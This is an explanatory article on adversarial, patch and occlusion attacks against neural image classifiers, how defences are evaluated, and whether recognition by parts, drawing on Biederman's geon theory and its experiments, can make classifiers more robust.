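# Recognising objects by their parts as a defence against adversarial and occlusion attacks on image classifiers

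## Image classifiers, the ways they are attacked, and recognition by parts

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "mug" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. An attacker can make such a network label a photograph of a truck "ostrich" by altering the image so slightly that a person notices nothing. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024), a survey of possible remedies, reproduces this example from the first report of the problem.

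In 1987 the psychologist Irving Biederman proposed that people recognise an object by finding a few simple solids in it, which he called geons, and noting how they fit together. A classifier that had to find an object's parts before naming it might be harder to fool.

### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers from 0 to 255 for its red, green and blue values. A 224 by 224 pixel image, a common input size for classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers.

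A convolutional network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. In the first layer, small filters slide across the image, and each computes a weighted sum of the few pixels beneath it. One filter may respond to edges, another to a patch of colour. The second layer does the same to the output of the first, so each of its units depends on a somewhat larger region of the image, and this continues up the stack. (Transformers, the other main design, cut the image into patches and mix information between distant patches.) The last layer produces one score z for every class, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

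pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

The weights in those sums come from training. For each training image, the computer calculates a loss, −log p for the correct class, which is large when the network gives that class a low probability. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. After many repetitions, the network labels most images correctly. But training corrects only the predicted label. It doesn't require the network to look for a handle on a mug, and if the grain of kitchen tables helps identify mugs, the network will use that too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, suspect that this is one reason why whole-image networks, which go straight from image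 to label, are easy to fool.

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that a classifier labels correctly. The usual test for large classifiers is the validation set of ImageNet, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories. Adversarial accuracy is the share that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack has altered the images within a stated limit. Clean accuracy is a poor predictor of adversarial accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists two networks, a Swin-B and an XCiT-M12, that both reach 75.3% on the same clean ImageNet images. Under the same attack, the Swin-B's accuracy falls to 38.8% and the XCiT-M12's to 47.0%.

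Adversarial accuracy is also an upper estimate, because a better attack may succeed on images where the tested attack failed. Only certified robustness, a proof that no attack within the limit can change the prediction, rules this out.

### Four ways to make a classifier fail

The truck that became an ostrich is a case of a small pixel perturbation. The attacker shifts every colour value in the image a little, up or down, and a budget ε (epsilon) caps the shift:

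‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and the left-hand side is the largest change to any single value. Software usually rescales the 0–255 range to 0–1, so budgets are written as fractions. With ε = 8/255, each value may change by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. *VanillaBench* (2026) gives 8/255 as the budget on the standard leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny images, and 4/255 for ImageNet. Some papers omit the denominator. Li and colleagues, for example, write ε = 8 for 8/255.

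To choose the shifts, the attacker borrows the machinery of training. The calculation that gives the effect of each weight on the loss can also give the effect of each pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common attack, repeats one step many times:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Each step moves every pixel value by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss L for the true class y, then clips any value that has moved more than ε from the original. The budget ε is kept small so that the result should not mislead people, though *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes perturbations within 8/255 that led human observers to similar mistakes.

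Occlusion, a more familiar problem, occurs when something in front of an object hides part of it. Test sets grade difficulty by how much of the object is hidden. OccludedPASCAL3D+, a set of photographs with occluders pasted in, has levels of 20–40%, 40–60% and 60–80% (*Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos*, 2026). The pattern of occlusion also matters. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) separates dispersed occluders, such as snow and rain, from contiguous ones, such as bars and blocks. The difference could be large for recognition by parts, because snow leaves some of every part visible, while a single block can hide a mug's entire handle.

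An adversarial patch is a visible region that the attacker designs to cause an error. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) describes it by a mask M, which is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and a pattern P. The altered image is then

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · P

In a patch attack, the attacker may paint anything inside a mask but cannot change the image outside it. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes such a pattern printed as a sticker. A network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence once the sticker lay on the table. Unlike an occluder, the sticker did not need to cover the banana. Its makers did not need to know the scene in advance, because they had optimised the pattern over many images, positions, sizes and rotations.

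The last challenge is a changed viewpoint. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a viewpoint by six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. A person walking around a chair still recognises it, but the change in viewpoint can change a network's answer. An attacker can also search over these six numbers, as they would over pixel values, for the views that raise the loss most.

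Small perturbations and patches need an opponent to compute them, but occlusion and odd viewpoints also occur without one. *OASIC* (2026) mentions autonomous navigation, surveillance and medical imaging as tasks in which the system sees only part of the object. An opponent can also exploit occlusion and viewpoint by choosing where to put the obstacle or the camera, so a test against such an opponent has to measure worst-case accuracy rather than average accuracy. If a classifier is right from 90% of viewpoints for every object, its average accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy is zero against an opponent who can pick any viewpoint.

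Resistance to one challenge does not guarantee resistance to another. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared 55 models and found that the standard defence against small perturbations made networks perform worse on most of its test sets of natural variation.

### Defences and how to test them

That standard defence is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

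min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each training image x, the inner part of the formula finds the perturbation δ, from the permitted set S, that raises the loss most. In practice, a few steps of PGD do this. The outer part then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered images, where E means the average over the data. The method takes a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack, and it protects mainly against the kind of perturbation in S, but it has held up better than almost any other defence.

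Other defences have a bad record. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty that passed peer review but that later analysis showed to be ineffective. This happens partly because of the information that attacks rely on. A white-box attack has the model's weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, and instead queries the model and watches how the answers change, or crafts the image on a substitute model and hopes that it also fools the target. White-box attacks are usually stronger, but most of them follow the gradient, and a defence can spoil the gradient without making the model any more robust, which is called gradient masking. If the gradient is zero, random, or full of tiny spikes, PGD fails to find the images that would fool the model, so the measured accuracy is high even though those images still exist within the budget.

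Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to catch such cases. It runs four attacks with fixed settings: two improved versions of PGD, one that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and a black-box attack that uses random search without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. For all but one of 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten points. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%, and another from 31.4% to zero. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47% to 44%.

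AutoAttack is still the standard tool (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026), but Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum. A serious test also needs an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this as an attack built after the defence is completely specified, using full knowledge of it.

A recent defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers by an unusual voting rule. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62% under AutoAttack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the noise and the voting rule were masking the gradient. They replaced the rule with a plain average, attacked that easier model, and tested the resulting images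 on the real one. They also averaged the gradient over many noisy runs and allowed more steps. These changes cut accuracy to 11%. A bug in the first version of their report had let the perturbations grow far beyond 8/255, which made the defence look even weaker than it was.

Testing a defence with an adaptive attack may not be enough to show that it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences, almost all of which had been tested with adaptive attacks by their inventors. One of their rules was to find the component on which a complicated defence depends and attack only that. They also held that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. But by early 2025 the best AI agent that Carlini and colleagues tried succeeded against 21% of real-world defence code, and agents have improved a lot since, so adaptive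 attacks are probably getting easier.

### Recognition by parts

A part-based classifier puts an intermediate stage between the pixels and the label. Take a mug.

1. Choose a vocabulary of parts. A mug needs an upright cylinder for the body and a curved tube for the handle. The designer can pick general shapes that recur in many objects, as geons do, or named parts such as "bird's head" that belong to one category.
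2. Detect the parts. In recent models a network does this by part segmentation: it labels every pixel "body", "handle" or "background".
3. Relate the parts. The handle should join the side of the body. If it arches over the top, the same two shapes make a bucket.
4. Decide the class. Each candidate gets a score for how well the parts and their arrangement fit it, and the best score wins.

Designs differ most in the last two steps. Li and colleagues use handwritten rules. Two parts count as linked if their regions in the image touch, and each class has a list of links to look for, such as a bird's torso with its head. Links that are common in the training images count for more, because some parts, such as a cat's legs, are often out of sight. *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a second, very small network, which receives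 only the map of parts, not the photograph, and learns how to use the parts' sizes and positions.

The hypothesis is that an attacker must corrupt several parts and their arrangement at once to fool a part-based model. To make such a model classify a mug as a bucket, the attacker would have to make the handle disappear from the side and a handle appear across the top, whereas a whole-image network can be fooled by any pattern that raises its score for "bucket", even one that doesn't look like anything.

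In theory, recognition by parts looks more promising against patches and occlusion than against small perturbations. Suppose an attack must corrupt three parts to change the label and has an even chance of corrupting each one. It would succeed one time in eight if those chances were independent, but they are not, because a single network detects all the parts and a single perturbation reaches all of them. The limit on the perturbation, ε, also applies to each pixel separately, so changing a mug's handle by the full amount leaves just as much allowance for its body. A patch or an occluder covers a limited area, so the attacker has to choose which parts to cover. Viewpoint is a different problem, because turning the mug can hide the handle behind the body without any attacker.

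The obvious objection is that the part detector is itself a neural network, so an attacker can target it directly. Li and colleagues tested their own model against such an attack. At each step, the attack raises the score of a false part label at every pixel and lowers the score of the true one. The false labels may come from a picture of another object, be random, or be "background" everywhere, so that no parts remain. Their choice of part labels strengthens the objection, because each class has its own separate set of parts. If an attacker makes the detector label a bird's head and torso as a dog's head and torso, the later stages of the model will assemble a dog from them.

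Rules about parts can also make a robustness test misleading. A check on whether two parts are linked gives a yes-or-no answer with no gradient for ordinary PGD to follow, so a high score against PGD would be weak evidence of robustness. Li and colleagues designed five adaptive attacks to get around the rule. Sitawarin and colleagues avoided the problem by making every step of their classifier differentiable. They also point to a 2020 defence that extracted an object's parts and raised an alarm if these did not fit the predicted label. Its inventors had not tested it against an attacker who knew about the check.

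## Biederman's theory of geons and the experiments behind it

Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, wanted to explain how people identify a single unexpected object. He left out cases where they infer what it is from context, such as recognising a shirt in a laundry pile from a bit of its fabric. People can name most objects after seeing them for a tenth of a second. They can also recognise objects that are seen from unfamiliar angles, partly hidden by leaves or missing parts, as well as models of chair they have never seen.

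Biederman concluded that recognition cannot depend on exact measurements. People are slow and unreliable at judging whether a line is 10, 12, 14, 16 or 18 cm long, and they get worse when they must judge several lengths at once. His theory therefore uses only distinctions with two or three values, such as straight or curved. He compared this with speech, where about 44 phonemes, which differ in a few simple contrasts, combine to form every English word.

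### From edges to a name

The first step is edge extraction, which turns the image into something like a line drawing, with a line wherever brightness, colour or texture changes.

The visual system then divides the drawing into regions at concavities, where the outline turns sharply inward. Two convex solids generally form a concavity where they join, as a mug's handle and body do. This step requires no knowledge of the object, and people agree almost unanimously on the parts of even an invented object that belongs to no category.

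At the same time, the visual system detects nonaccidental properties of the lines. Biederman used five: straightness, smooth curvature, symmetry, parallelism, and lines that end at a common point. A curved wire can look straight, but only from a few special viewpoints, so a straight line in the image is good evidence of a straight edge in the object. By contrast, metric properties, such as length, degree of curvature or the ratio of length to width, vary continuously as the object turns. Lines that end at a common point form corners, which help tell solids apart. Unlike a cylinder, a brick seen from a typical angle has a Y-shaped corner in the middle, where three straight edges meet.

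These properties identify the geon in each region. They are all present in the flat image, so identifying a geon does not require first reconstructing the object in three dimensions. Biederman left open whether people represent geons as solids or only as characteristic arrangements of lines.

The geons and the relations between them make up a structural description. Moving the arch on a brick from a long side to a short side changes the object from an attaché case to a strongbox. The last step compares this description with all the descriptions in memory at once. Partial matches count, and a match is stronger when the image and the stored object share more components.

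In Biederman's theory, the visual system normally identifies geons from the image alone, without help from expectations. Anything that delays or impairs the identification of geons should therefore delay or impair recognition of the object, and most of Biederman's experiments test that prediction.

### Thirty-six geons and 154 million objects

A geon is a simple kind of generalised cone, the solid that a flat shape (the cross-section) sweeps out as it moves along an axis. A circle moving along a straight line sweeps out a cylinder, or a cone if the circle grows as it moves. Biederman varied the cross-section and the axis in four ways, each of which produces a nonaccidental property in the image.

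| Attribute | Values | Trace in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the cross-section | straight; curved | straight or curved lines |
| Symmetry of the cross-section | same after reflection and quarter turns (square, circle); after reflection only (rectangle, ellipse); asymmetrical | degree of symmetry |
| Size along the axis | constant; growing; growing then shrinking | parallel sides; non-parallel sides; sides that bulge |
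| Axis | straight; curved | straight or curved sides |

The contrasts combine to give 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 geons. For example, a circle that grows and then shrinks along a straight axis gives a lemon, and one that grows along a curved axis gives a horn. The total depends on which contrasts the theory includes. Biederman considered adding seven flat geons for parts such as a penguin's flipper, and *Human Image Understanding* (Biederman, 1992) used only 24.

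To count the possible objects, Biederman also needed the number of ways to join two geons. He allowed three relative sizes (larger, smaller, about equal) and three positions (above, below, beside). Position is undefined for objects like forks, which have no fixed top, so he multiplied the three positions by 0.8 to get 2.4. The join can be end to end or end to side, and it can use a long or a short surface of each geon. This gives

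3 × 2.4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 57.6 relations

36 × 36 × 57.6 ≈ 74,649 two-geon objects

74,649 × 36 × 57.6 ≈ 154 million three-geon objects

The count is somewhat too high because it treats a brick above a cylinder and a cylinder below a brick as different objects. This double counting hardly matters when the total is compared with the number of objects people know, which Biederman estimated at 30,000. He started with about 1,500 common categories, a figure based partly on a sample of dictionary pages, then doubled that number to be safe and allowed for ten differently shaped types in each category.

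Possible three-geon objects outnumber the objects people know by about 5,000 to one, so Biederman inferred that two or three geons should identify almost any object. This assumes that known objects are spread fairly evenly among the possible ones, which he supported only with informal demonstrations. Horses, cows and deer, for example, surely have similar geon descriptions. The count shows that the geon vocabulary is large enough, but an attacker who wants a wrong label can target the most similar object, so a large average distance between objects gives little protection.

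### Naming objects with parts or lines missing

Biederman, Ginny Ju and John Clapper tested whether a few geons are enough to recognise an object. They used line drawings of 36 common objects, nine each with two, three, six and nine components. A lamp had two, for example, and an elephant nine. The artists did not know the list of geons. Forty-eight people saw each drawing for 100 milliseconds, followed by a jumble of lines to stop further processing, and named the object as fast as they could. Some drawings were complete, and others showed only the object's largest components, such as an aeroplane's fuselage and two wings.

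People correctly named almost 90% of objects with six or nine components when they saw only three or four of those components. They made hardly any errors on complete drawings, and named complete complex objects slightly faster than simple ones. If people recognised objects by tracing the outline, the complex ones should have taken longer.

This is close to a best case for missing parts, though, because the experimenters kept the largest components, and sometimes a small one that revealed what the object was, such as an animal's eye. A real occluder may cover those components. Biederman acknowledged that a study of occlusion would have to vary which components remained.

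Biederman and Ju also compared line drawings with professional colour photographs, shown for 50 to 100 milliseconds. People responded to the photographs 11 milliseconds faster on average but made 3.9% more errors, so neither had a clear advantage. Colour did not help even with objects such as bananas, whose colour is a good clue. However, the photographs had clear, high-contrast edges, and Biederman expected colour and texture to help more where edges are hard to find.

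Other experiments removed pieces of line instead of whole components. If the visual system divides objects at concavities and fills gaps by continuing lines smoothly, the position of the gaps should matter more than their total length. Biederman made two damaged versions of each of 35 drawings. In the recoverable version, the gaps were in the middle of lines, where smooth continuation would fill them. In the nonrecoverable version, the gaps were at the concavities, and extending the remaining lines would bridge the concavity. On a cup, for example, the curve of the handle continued into the back rim. He also altered corners and introduced false symmetry.

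The median error rate for the nonrecoverable drawings was 100%, and five seconds of viewing did not help. Even people who had just seen the intact drawings failed on more than 60% of them. For the recoverable drawings, the error rate was 65% at 100 milliseconds, but people named them accurately when they had longer, evidently because filling in the gaps takes time.

The nonrecoverable drawings had both missing corners and false joins, so Biederman and Thomas Blickle ran another experiment to separate the two effects. They deleted 25%, 45% or 65% of the lines in 18 drawings, either at the corners or in the middle of edges, and avoided false joins in both cases. When 65% was deleted and people had 100 milliseconds to look, the error rate was 54% with the corners missing and 31% with the middles missing. With less deletion or more time, the difference was slight, and at 750 milliseconds both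 rates were below 10%. Corners therefore help people recognise objects at a glance, but people can recognise objects without them. The earlier drawings were unreadable mainly because of the false joins, which suggest the wrong parts.

Another experiment is relevant to how dispersed occluders, such as snow, differ from a solid block. Biederman and his colleagues removed the same amount of line from drawings of complex objects, either as whole components or as gaps spread over all of them. When the drawings were shown for 65 milliseconds, people did better with a few intact components. When they were shown for 200 milliseconds, people responded faster to the drawings with spread-out gaps. Biederman's explanation is that intact components are available immediately but give a weaker match, whereas damaged components must first be repaired but then give a complete one.

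These results fit the theory, and Biederman reported that each had been replicated at least once. They support recognition by some kind of part, but not geons in particular. He said that none of the naming experiments tested his particular set of geons, or even whether the number of components has a limit.

### Priming with complementary halves

People name a picture faster and more accurately if they saw the same object a few minutes earlier, an effect called priming. In a 1991 experiment that Biederman summarises, he and E. E. Cooper used priming to find out whether people retain an object's lines, its parts or a model of the whole after first seeing it.

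They split each drawing into two complementary halves that shared no lines and together made up the whole drawing. One method divided alternate edges and corners of every part between the halves, so each half still showed traces of all the parts. The other put half the parts in one image and the rest in the other. People named one half in a first round. In a second round, they saw the same half, the complementary half, or a differently shaped object with the same name, such as a grand piano after an upright one. Responses to the differently shaped object measured how much of the benefit from the first round came merely from having the word or concept ready.

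When the halves had alternate lines of the same parts, the complement helped as much as the identical image, and both helped more than the different piano. Visual memory had apparently not kept the particular lines. But when the halves had different parts, the complement helped no more than the different piano did, and the identical image helped much more. Since both halves belonged to the same piano, the visual memory was of the parts rather than the whole object.

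Cooper and Biederman then showed people only the largest geon of an object immediately before the object, and this had no effect. Biederman compared it to priming a five-letter word with one letter. He took the result as evidence that memory also stores the relations between geons, though he still thought some other explanations of the 1991 experiment were possible.

People probably don't represent objects only by their parts. Hollis, Humphreys and Allen (2021), in *Intermediate, Wholistic Shape Representation in Object Recognition*, found that people made faster decisions about an object when a shape with a similar overall form came before it. They concluded that the visual system also represents the whole shape, and does so without attention. This need not contradict Biederman and Cooper's 1991 result, because they measured effects that lasted for minutes, while Hollis and colleagues measured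 short-term priming. But it counts against a theory in which parts are the only route to recognition.

### Nonaccidental against metric change

Geons could only work as Biederman proposed if people notice a nonaccidental change, such as from straight to curved, more reliably than a metric change, such as in length. To compare the two fairly, Biederman and Bar (1999), in *One-shot viewpoint invariance in matching novel objects*, made unfamiliar objects out of two solids and chose nonaccidental and metric changes that people detected equally well when the object did not turn. In the main test, people saw one object for 400 milliseconds and, after a mask, a second object for 300 milliseconds in a different place. They then said whether the two were the same.

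When the second object was also rotated in depth, by 57 degrees on average, errors on nonaccidental changes rose by only 3.3 percentage points. Errors on metric changes rose by 46.2 points, to 59.5%, which is worse than guessing. People mostly called the two objects the same, presumably because rotation also changes apparent length.

The calibration did not hold in a second experiment, which mixed rotated and unrotated trials. Metric changes became harder to detect than nonaccidental ones even when the object had not turned. Biederman and Bar suspected that uncertainty about orientation used up attention, and that metric judgements need more of it. The large gap after rotation is hard to dismiss, but researchers still disagree about how far human recognition in general is independent of viewpoint.

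In *Representation of Shape in Individuals From a Culture With Minimal Exposure to...*, Biederman, Yue and Davidoff (2009) tested whether people learn to attend to nonaccidental properties by growing up among manufactured objects such as bricks, cans and toy shape sorters. They compared eight American students with fifteen Himba, a seminomadic people in Namibia who own few such objects, tested in remote camps. Participants had to pick which of two geons matched a sample. The researchers used a model of the filters in early visual cortex to ensure that nonaccidental and metric changes altered the image by the same amount. The advantage in error rate for nonaccidental changes was 19% for the Himba and 18% for the students.

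The sensitivity therefore doesn't seem to depend on living with manufactured shapes. The experiment also shows that people can notice one change to an image much more easily than another of equal size, a difference that an attacker's budget ε doesn't measure.

### Objections to the theory as psychology

Many natural things do not look like combinations of bricks and cylinders. Biederman restricted the theory to objects with definite boundaries, roughly those that English names with a count noun. He conjectured that people recognise water, sand and snow mainly by colour and texture. He pointed to curved geons, such as the horn and the gourd, to account for animals and plants. He also argued that people ignore small irregularities at first, so they recognise an aeroplane wing before they notice the exact shape of its cross-section. He thought some objects, such as hairbrushes, needed a texture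 as well as geons, since nobody identifies each bristle. These replies answer much of the objection, but a bush also has a count noun and a boundary, and it is not obvious which two or three geons would identify it.

Members of one category are also hard to tell apart by their parts. The largest components of an Asian and an African elephant, for example, are the same. Biederman's 1987 theory was about the first, rapid classification, for which "elephant" is enough, and he accepted that finer distinctions could need more detail, colour or texture. In *Recognizing Depth-Rotated Objects*, Biederman (2001) went further and argued that most fine distinctions in daily life also rely on nonaccidental differences. People tell a round table from a square one without measuring anything, and when he asked visitors to distinguish two identical office chairs, they looked for a scratch or a stain. He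 made an exception for faces, which people probably compare by metric detail. The scratch is a weak example for a theory of parts, because it is a surface mark and not a geon. Image classifiers face the same problem, because ImageNet has separate categories for many breeds of dog, and two terriers have much the same geons.

Critics have also objected that the theory gives surface and texture too small a role. Biederman's main reply is the comparison of line drawings with photographs, which shows that people can recognise objects without colour and texture when the edges are clear. It leaves open whether they use colour and texture when the edges are poor.

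Engineers have raised a more practical complaint, that clean geons are difficult to extract from a photograph. The network that Hummel and Biederman built to implement the theory could process only simplified line drawings. Biederman blamed the edge-finding programs of the time. He argued that it must be possible to separate an object's edges from shadows and surface markings, because people do it easily. He also cited work from 1996 that recovered the generalised cones of a complex object from a single greyscale image. But people's ability to separate edges doesn't show how a machine should do it, and the theory describes the edge-extraction step only in outline.

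### What kinds of robustness the theory predicts

Biederman summed up the theory's predictions in a principle of componential recovery: if people can readily identify an object's components and their arrangement, they will recognise the object quickly and accurately. The principle implies three kinds of robustness, each with a limit.

- **Loss of contour.** Recognition should survive gaps in the lines as long as smooth continuation can restore the geons, though it will take longer. It should fail when the remaining lines join up into the wrong parts.
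- **Missing parts.** Two or three geons in the right relation should usually be enough, with a weaker match for each one lost. Recognition should fail when the visible geons also fit other objects.
- **Rotation in depth.** A new viewpoint should cost little if it shows the same geons in the same relations. It should cost a lot when it hides important parts, or when the viewer looks straight along the main axis, so that a cylinder appears as a disc.

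Biederman's theory and experiments do not predict the effects of optimised pixel noise. The theory assumes that edge extraction works, and a perturbation within 8/255 usually leaves the visible edges in place, so Biederman had no reason to expect one to mislead people. But the theory does not describe how a neural network calculates edges or parts, and attackers exploit those calculations.

His argument about ordinary noise does not carry over to deliberate attacks either. Biederman explained that a car behind foliage stays recognisable because, to prevent recognition, random obstructions would have to hide a concavity and also break the lines at the points where they could join up wrongly. He considered this extremely unlikely to happen by chance. But an attacker can choose where to put the damage, and Biederman's own nonrecoverable drawings show how effective that can be when the person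 choosing knows the theory. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, the damage in these drawings is plainly visible. Its effect is also different, since people who failed to recognise the drawings mostly said that they didn't know and rarely named a wrong object, whereas the network fooled by the toaster sticker gave its wrong answer with high confidence.

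## Networks trained on geons and other simple solids

Biederman's theory does not explain how to compute geons from pixels, so anyone testing geons in a neural network must first train it to recognise them. Yamada, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with rendered images in *Three-Dimensional Reconstruction Pre-Training as a Prior to Improve Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, then attacked the trained networks. Each image contains a single geon and is labelled with its type. The experiments can therefore show how reliably a network identifies one part under attack, but not whether combining several parts makes an object harder to misclassify.

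### Single geons under attack

The dataset, Geon3D, has 40 geons instead of Biederman's 36. Yamada and colleagues kept his distinctions between straight and curved axes and between straight-edged and curved cross-sections, but ignored whether the cross-section is symmetrical. They added a fourth pattern to his three for how the cross-section changes size along the axis, in which it shrinks and then grows. They also distinguished geons by the shape of the end, which can be flat, pointed or rounded.

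The full dataset contains every geon stretched or squashed along three axes, with 11 factors between 0.5 and 1.5 for each axis, giving 11³ = 1,331 versions of each. With 50 random camera positions per version, it has about 2.7 million images. Stretching changes a geon's measurements but not its type, so measurements alone do not reliably indicate the label. The classification tests used only ten types, with 10,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Some of the ten are similar. A cone and a horn, for example, differ only in whether the axis is straight or curved.

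The hypothesis was that a network would be harder to fool if it had first learned to reconstruct solids in three dimensions. This pretraining worked as follows:

1. An encoder, in this case a standard convolutional network called ResNet-18, turns one image of a geon into a list of numbers.
2. A second network takes that list and a point in space, and predicts whether the point lies inside the solid and what colour the surface has there.
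3. A renderer follows the line of sight through each pixel until it meets the predicted surface, and so draws a picture. Training reduces the difference between this picture and a real image of the same geon.

The encoder can receive one view while the renderer has to draw another, so the list of numbers must carry information about the solid as well as the picture. Yamada and colleagues then kept only the encoder, added a layer that outputs a label, and trained the result as a classifier. The classifier is still a whole-image network, because it never lists parts or builds a solid before it outputs a label.

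Learning about solids gave no protection by itself. When Yamada and colleagues trained the pretrained encoder on unaltered geon images, it had no robustness to attack. They therefore combined the pretraining with adversarial training and compared the result with adversarial training alone, using AutoAttack on both. They tested two kinds of budget. One was the familiar cap on the change to each pixel value, also written L∞. The other, L2, caps the overall size of the change:

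√( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² ) ≤ ε

An L2 attacker can put most of the allowed perturbation into a few pixels. The researchers plotted the attack results as curves, and the table shows the effect of adding 3D pretraining. ShapeNet, in the last row, is a collection of 3D models of everyday objects. The researchers used 13 of its categories and 130,000 training images.

| Test images | L∞ attacks | L2 attacks |
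|---|---|---|
| Geons on black | slightly better at 8/255, worse at large budgets | worse overall |
| Geons on random textures | better at every budget | slightly better at small budgets, worse on average |
| ShapeNet objects | better at every budget | better at every budget |

Yamada and colleagues did not know why the benefit was missing for the simplest images. The object masks may be part of the reason. The reconstruction method they used for geons needs a mask marking the object's pixels in every training image. These masks help the encoder separate the object from the background, which is useful only if the background is distracting. But masks cannot explain the whole benefit, because the main method for ShapeNet did not need them.

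The ShapeNet experiment also has the better control. The researchers pretrained other encoders to reproduce flat images, then followed the same procedure. These encoders did worse than the 3D versions as the attacks grew stronger, which suggests that the geometry matters and not just the extra training. Most of the results come from a single training run, however, so small differences between the curves mean little. *Exploiting 3D Shape Bias towards Robust Vision*, a 2021 workshop version, reported better adversarial robustness without the exception for black backgrounds, as well as better resistance to rotation, shift and changes of viewpoint.

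The clearest results come from a test without any attack. Yamada and colleagues paired each type of geon with one kind of background texture during training, such as stripes or polka dots, then moved every texture to a different geon for the test. A classifier that used only texture would score zero. 3D pretraining raised accuracy from 10.8% to 35.6% with L2 adversarial training, and from 79.0% to 84.2% with L∞ adversarial training. Switching from L2 to L∞ helped far more, raising accuracy by 68 points without pretraining.

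*Enhancing 2D Representation Learning with a 3D Prior* (2024) found a similar effect in DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision network. Further training on 3D reconstruction increased its shape bias on images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, and larger versions of the network showed a greater increase. But a preference for shape does not guarantee resistance to perturbations. In the geon experiments, 3D pretraining more than tripled the L2-trained network's accuracy on misleading backgrounds, but on random textures it lowered average accuracy under L2 attack.

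### Removing geons from four-part objects

For a Harvard student thesis, *Examining the Role of Parts in Object Recognition for Artificial Neural Networks*, Fogel built 50 simple objects of four geons each in animation software and rendered hundreds of thousands of images of them from many angles. Fogel trained seven networks to name the objects, then tested them on images with one, two or three geons removed. Five were variants of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The other two were copies of a deeper network, SE-ResNet-50, one previously trained on objects and the other on faces, with their features kept fixed after that earlier training. Fifty-five people did a similar task.

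The AlexNet variants lost accuracy roughly in proportion to the number of geons removed. People did better on the harder images but showed a similar overall pattern. The SE-ResNet-50 trained on objects beat the one trained on faces on every test set. Fogel concluded that networks with the right training may be capable of humanlike recognition by components.

A gradual decline is not enough to support that conclusion. Suppose each object consisted of four different geons chosen at random from the 36, and an ideal observer could identify every remaining geon but used no information about size or position. This observer would name about 99% of the objects correctly with one geon missing, 80% with two missing and 18% with three missing. Its accuracy would fall slightly at first and then sharply. One would expect a steady decline from a classifier that adds up evidence from many regions of the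 image, whether or not those regions match geons. People show a similar decline, but two systems can lose accuracy at a similar rate for different reasons.

Fogel's networks were also whole-image networks, and the thesis tested the effect of missing parts, not of attacks. Deleting a geon from a rendered object is a milder test than occlusion in a photograph, because a real occluder adds its own edges and textures, which a network may mistake for another part.

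### Why geons are difficult to find in photographs

Rendered geons come with correct labels because the program that draws them specifies each shape. Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s tried to find geons in photographs of real objects and mostly failed. In 1993 a panel that included Biederman discussed the problem at an artificial intelligence conference. Dickinson, Bergevin and colleagues (1997) concluded in *Panel report* that researchers still had to settle many issues before geon-based systems could be of practical use.

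Geons had attracted engineers because they make the search for a matching object much shorter. A program that matches corners three at a time has about 2.9 million possible pairings between an image with 30 corners and a stored object with 10. If the image and the object each have three geons, there are only six. But more complex parts are harder to recover from an image, especially with noise and occlusion, as Dickinson (1999) explained in *Object Representation and Recognition*.

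His example was a striped coffee cup. The edges between the stripes may be the sharpest in the photograph, but they are unrelated to the cup's shape. A program has to ignore them and group the remaining edges into the outline of a cylinder. Researchers seldom attempted this step, and many used untextured objects instead. Dickinson also found the list of geons somewhat arbitrary. Biederman included tapering but not twisting, and he could as well have chosen three or five attributes as four.

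Pilu and Fisher (1996), in *Recovery of Generic Solid Parts by Parametrically Deformable Aspects*, noted that earlier programs had generally needed almost perfect line drawings. Their program instead worked from the edges that a standard edge detector finds in a real image. It described a candidate geon by 12 numbers for its size, shape, position and orientation, drew the outline such a solid would have, and compared that outline with the edges.

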